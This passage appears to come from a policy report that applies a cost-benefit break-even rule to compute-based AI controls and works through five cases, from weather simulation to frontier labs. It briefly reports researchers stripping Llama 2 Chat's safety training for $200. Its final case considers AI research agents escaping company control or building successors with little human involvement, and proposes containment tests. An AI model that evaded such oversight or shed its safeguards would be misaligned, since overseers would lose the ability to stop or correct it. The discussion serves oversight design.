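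Pindyck also notes that governments can often begin with a policy of limited scope, so they rarely have to choose between acting now and never acting. Legislators could, for example, require notice of large training runs under a rule that expires after two years unless they renew it. Unlike a permanent ban or a permanent exemption, this rule would be easy to undo and would give them information in the meantime.

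Little evidence exists about how large these effects are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. An official should probably estimate those first and use irreversibility to decide close cases.

### A break-even rule

A rough calculation can show whether a control is even in the right range. Control a class of activity if

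Δp × H > N × c

Here Δp is how much the control would reduce the yearly probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm in money, N is the number of activities the control covers each year, and c is the cost of the control per activity. That cost should include paperwork, delay, abandoned projects, and a share of the regulator's budget.

All figures in these calculations are invented. Suppose the harm would cost $1 trillion. Covering 20,000 small training runs at $50,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, so the control would have to reduce the yearly probability of the harm by at least 0.1 percentage points to pay for itself. Covering 20 frontier runs at $5 million each would cost $100 million a year, so a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. The frontier control needs only a tenth of the effect, even though it costs a hundred times as much per run.

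A control can pass this test and still be a worse choice than a cheaper one. Suppose a $5 million assessment of each frontier run would reduce the probability by 0.025 percentage points. Its expected benefit would be $250 million and its total cost $100 million. Now suppose a simple report costing $100,000 per run would reduce the probability by 0.02 points. Its expected benefit would be $200 million and its total cost $2 million. Choosing the assessment over the report would add $98 million in costs but only $50 million in benefits. The official should therefore choose the report, unless the harm is larger or the assessment more effective than assumed here.

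#### Why people reach different answers

Nobody can look up Δp. It helps to split it into three guesses:

Δp = p × s × e

The yearly probability of the catastrophe without the control is p, the share of that danger that comes from the activity is s, and the fraction of that share that the control would prevent is e. Suppose three people disagree only about p. They agree that small runs account for 5% of the danger and frontier runs for 80%, and that a control would prevent a fifth of the danger from either.

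| Yearly chance of catastrophe (p) | Fall from controlling small runs (needs 0.1 points) | Fall from controlling frontier runs (needs 0.01 points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 points | 0.0016 points | Exempt both |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.16 points | Exempt small runs, control frontier runs |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 3.2 points | Control both |

All three are using the rule correctly, and they can agree on a policy without agreeing on p. With these guesses, everyone who estimates p at between about 0.06% and 10% a year would control the frontier runs and exempt the small ones. That range is very wide, which probably explains why so many proposals, from people with quite different fears, set a high threshold.

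The agreement breaks down if people also disagree about where the danger comes from. Someone who thinks small runs account for half the danger would control them as soon as p exceeded 1%. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, small runs will account for a larger share of the danger, and more people will conclude that small runs should be controlled.

#### What the rule leaves out

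The rule does not account for rights. Suppose a control let officials read a million people's medical records. A policymaker could put a price on each person's loss of privacy and include it in c, but a court would not let the government read anyone's records just because the calculation favored it. It is better to apply the proportionality test as a separate condition and reject any control that fails it, whatever the calculation shows.

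The total cost of a control doesn't show who pays it. A control that costs 20,000 developers $50,000 each has the same total cost as one that costs 20 developers $50 million each. The first might close hundreds of small laboratories, while the second might only delay a few rich companies. The people at risk are often a different group from those who pay or benefit. For example, a pandemic would kill many people who had never gained anything from AI. Officials can reduce an unfair burden with fee waivers or public money, which change who pays without weakening the control.

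This calculation is also unreliable for very large harms. If H were $1,000 trillion, a control on the 20,000 small runs would be justified if it reduced the probability of the harm by only one in a million. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely, so someone who puts a high enough dollar figure on human extinction can justify almost any restriction. But refusing to consider small probabilities at all would justify ignoring any danger that hasn't yet happened. Requiring evidence for each step towards the harm gives some protection against unjustified restrictions, but it will also exclude a few real dangers that nobody understands yet.

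Even when the probabilities are this uncertain, the official can publish their guesses for p, s and e. Critics can then say which number they dispute, and a later review can compare the guesses with what happened. If an agency expected a reporting duty to uncover two unsafe training runs a year and it uncovers none in three years, the agency overestimated either the danger or the duty's effectiveness.

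### Five cases

These decisions assume compute thresholds close to those in current law.

#### A weather simulation on a large cluster: exempt

A national weather service runs its forecasts on a cluster of several thousand chips. The worst plausible harm is a wrong forecast, which could lead to deaths in a storm, but a control designed for AI would not prevent one. The forecasting uses a lot of compute but produces no AI model. Sastry and colleagues exclude computing unrelated to AI from their scheme for similar reasons.

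A forecasting service's cluster may look like an AI training site from outside. If the law has a register of large clusters, this one should be on it. The regulator can ask the service once whether it trains models there, and doesn't need to inspect the forecasts. The exemption should cover the forecasting but not the cluster itself, since the same chips could train an AI model overnight.

Many weather services now use AI models as well, but these are small. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading one, in about four weeks on 32 chips, using roughly a thousandth of the computation set by the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The answer would change if the service rented out the cluster, or used the cluster's idle time, to train a general-purpose model above the threshold. The same rules should apply to that training run as to any other.

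#### A hospital running a model on patient records: exempt

The worst plausible harms are a missed diagnosis and a leak of confidential records. Both can be terrible for patients, but the hospital can be sued, its regulator can intervene, and neither harm depends on large compute. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) argues that sector-specific rules are better suited to the downstream effects of AI than compute thresholds are.

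The hospital needs very little compute. Suppose it runs 500 records a day, each 10,000 tokens long, through a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.7 × 10^17 operations a day. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about 16 minutes, although the hospital may need several chips to hold the whole model.

A compute control would also do badly on the EDPS checklist. It would affect thousands of patients, involve highly sensitive data, and let an inspector draw very precise conclusions about private lives, with almost no gain in safety. The answer would change if a large hospital group used its records to train a general-purpose model above the threshold. The group should then report its training compute like any other developer, without giving the regulator access to the records.

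#### A start-up adapting an open-weight model: exempt

A start-up might download DeepSeek-V3, an open model, and train it on another 100 million tokens to answer questions about tax. The extra training would take about 2.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/150,000 of the original training. It would add very little risk, because the model was already available to everyone.

A control on such work would mostly affect honest companies. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A criminal could do the same with a newer model and would not register first. Registering 20,000 projects like this at $50,000 each would cost $1 billion. To justify that, registration would have to reduce the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which seems very unlikely. Testing the original model before its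 developer releases it would do more good and affect far fewer companies.

The answer would change if the start-up were adding a dangerous skill that the original model lacked. For example, a security company might train a model on thousands of working cyberattacks to test its customers' defences. The company should keep its exemption from compute controls provided that it secures the weights and has the model tested before publishing them. A delay is most likely to be justified before publication, because the company can't take the weights back afterwards.

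#### A university training a model on biological sequences: exempt with conditions

A university group trains a model on the genetic sequences of viruses, including some that infect people. The worst plausible harm is that someone uses the model to make a pathogen more dangerous, which could kill millions of people and could not be undone. But the amount of compute used to train such a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

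The conditions should therefore depend on the data. The group would notify its biosafety committee before training, keep the weights secure, and let someone test the model before publishing it. If 100 projects a year needed this review at $20,000 each, the total cost would be $2 million. The review would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly probability of a trillion-dollar harm by two in a million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but the review costs little enough that a modest belief in the danger justifies it.

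Enforcement would have to rely on those who know about the research, such as funders, journals and the committee itself, because the research couldn't be detected from the chips it uses. The same conditions should apply to companies. Orders for synthetic DNA also need screening, since a model can't make a virus by itself.

The contents of the training data matter most here. If the group left out viruses that infect people, and viruses related to those, it should be fully exempt. If tests showed that models of this kind could really help someone trying to make a pandemic virus, the group should need approval before training one, not just notification.

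#### A frontier company using its own models for AI research: control

A leading AI company has thousands of agents designing, running and judging experiments that will shape its next model. The worst plausible harms are that the agents escape the company's control or produce a much more dangerous model before anyone outside knows about it. As the Hugging Face breach showed, waiting until a company releases a product could be too late.

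Running AI research agents depends on large compute, but a threshold for training runs would miss much of it. A company with 100,000 H100s at 30% utilisation can perform 10^26 operations in 39 days, and if it uses them to run research agents, they don't count as the training of any particular model. A control should count all the compute that the company uses for AI research, or apply to the company as a whole, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

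The official should start with the measures that interfere least. The company could report how much compute its agents use for research and how much of their work no person checks, and let independent assessors test whether it can contain and stop the agents. It would not need permission for each experiment. If ten companies had to do this at $20 million a year each, which they can afford, the total would be $200 million a year. To justify that cost, the measures would need to reduce the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar harm by at least 0.02 percentage points.

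Enforcement is the weakest part of the case. From outside, a data centre that runs research agents looks much like one that answers customers' questions, so assessors would need access to the company's records and staff. Employees who report that the company gave a false account would need legal protection. Assessors could examine sensitive code on the company's premises to reduce the risk of leaks. The rule should expire unless legislators renew it, because nobody has much experience of supervising this kind of research.

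The answer depends on how much the agents do without people. If researchers still chose every experiment and checked the results, and the models mainly wrote code for them, the report alone would probably be enough. If assessors found that the agents could build a more capable successor with hardly any human involvement, and that the company couldn't reliably stop them, the government would have good reason to halt the work until the company could.
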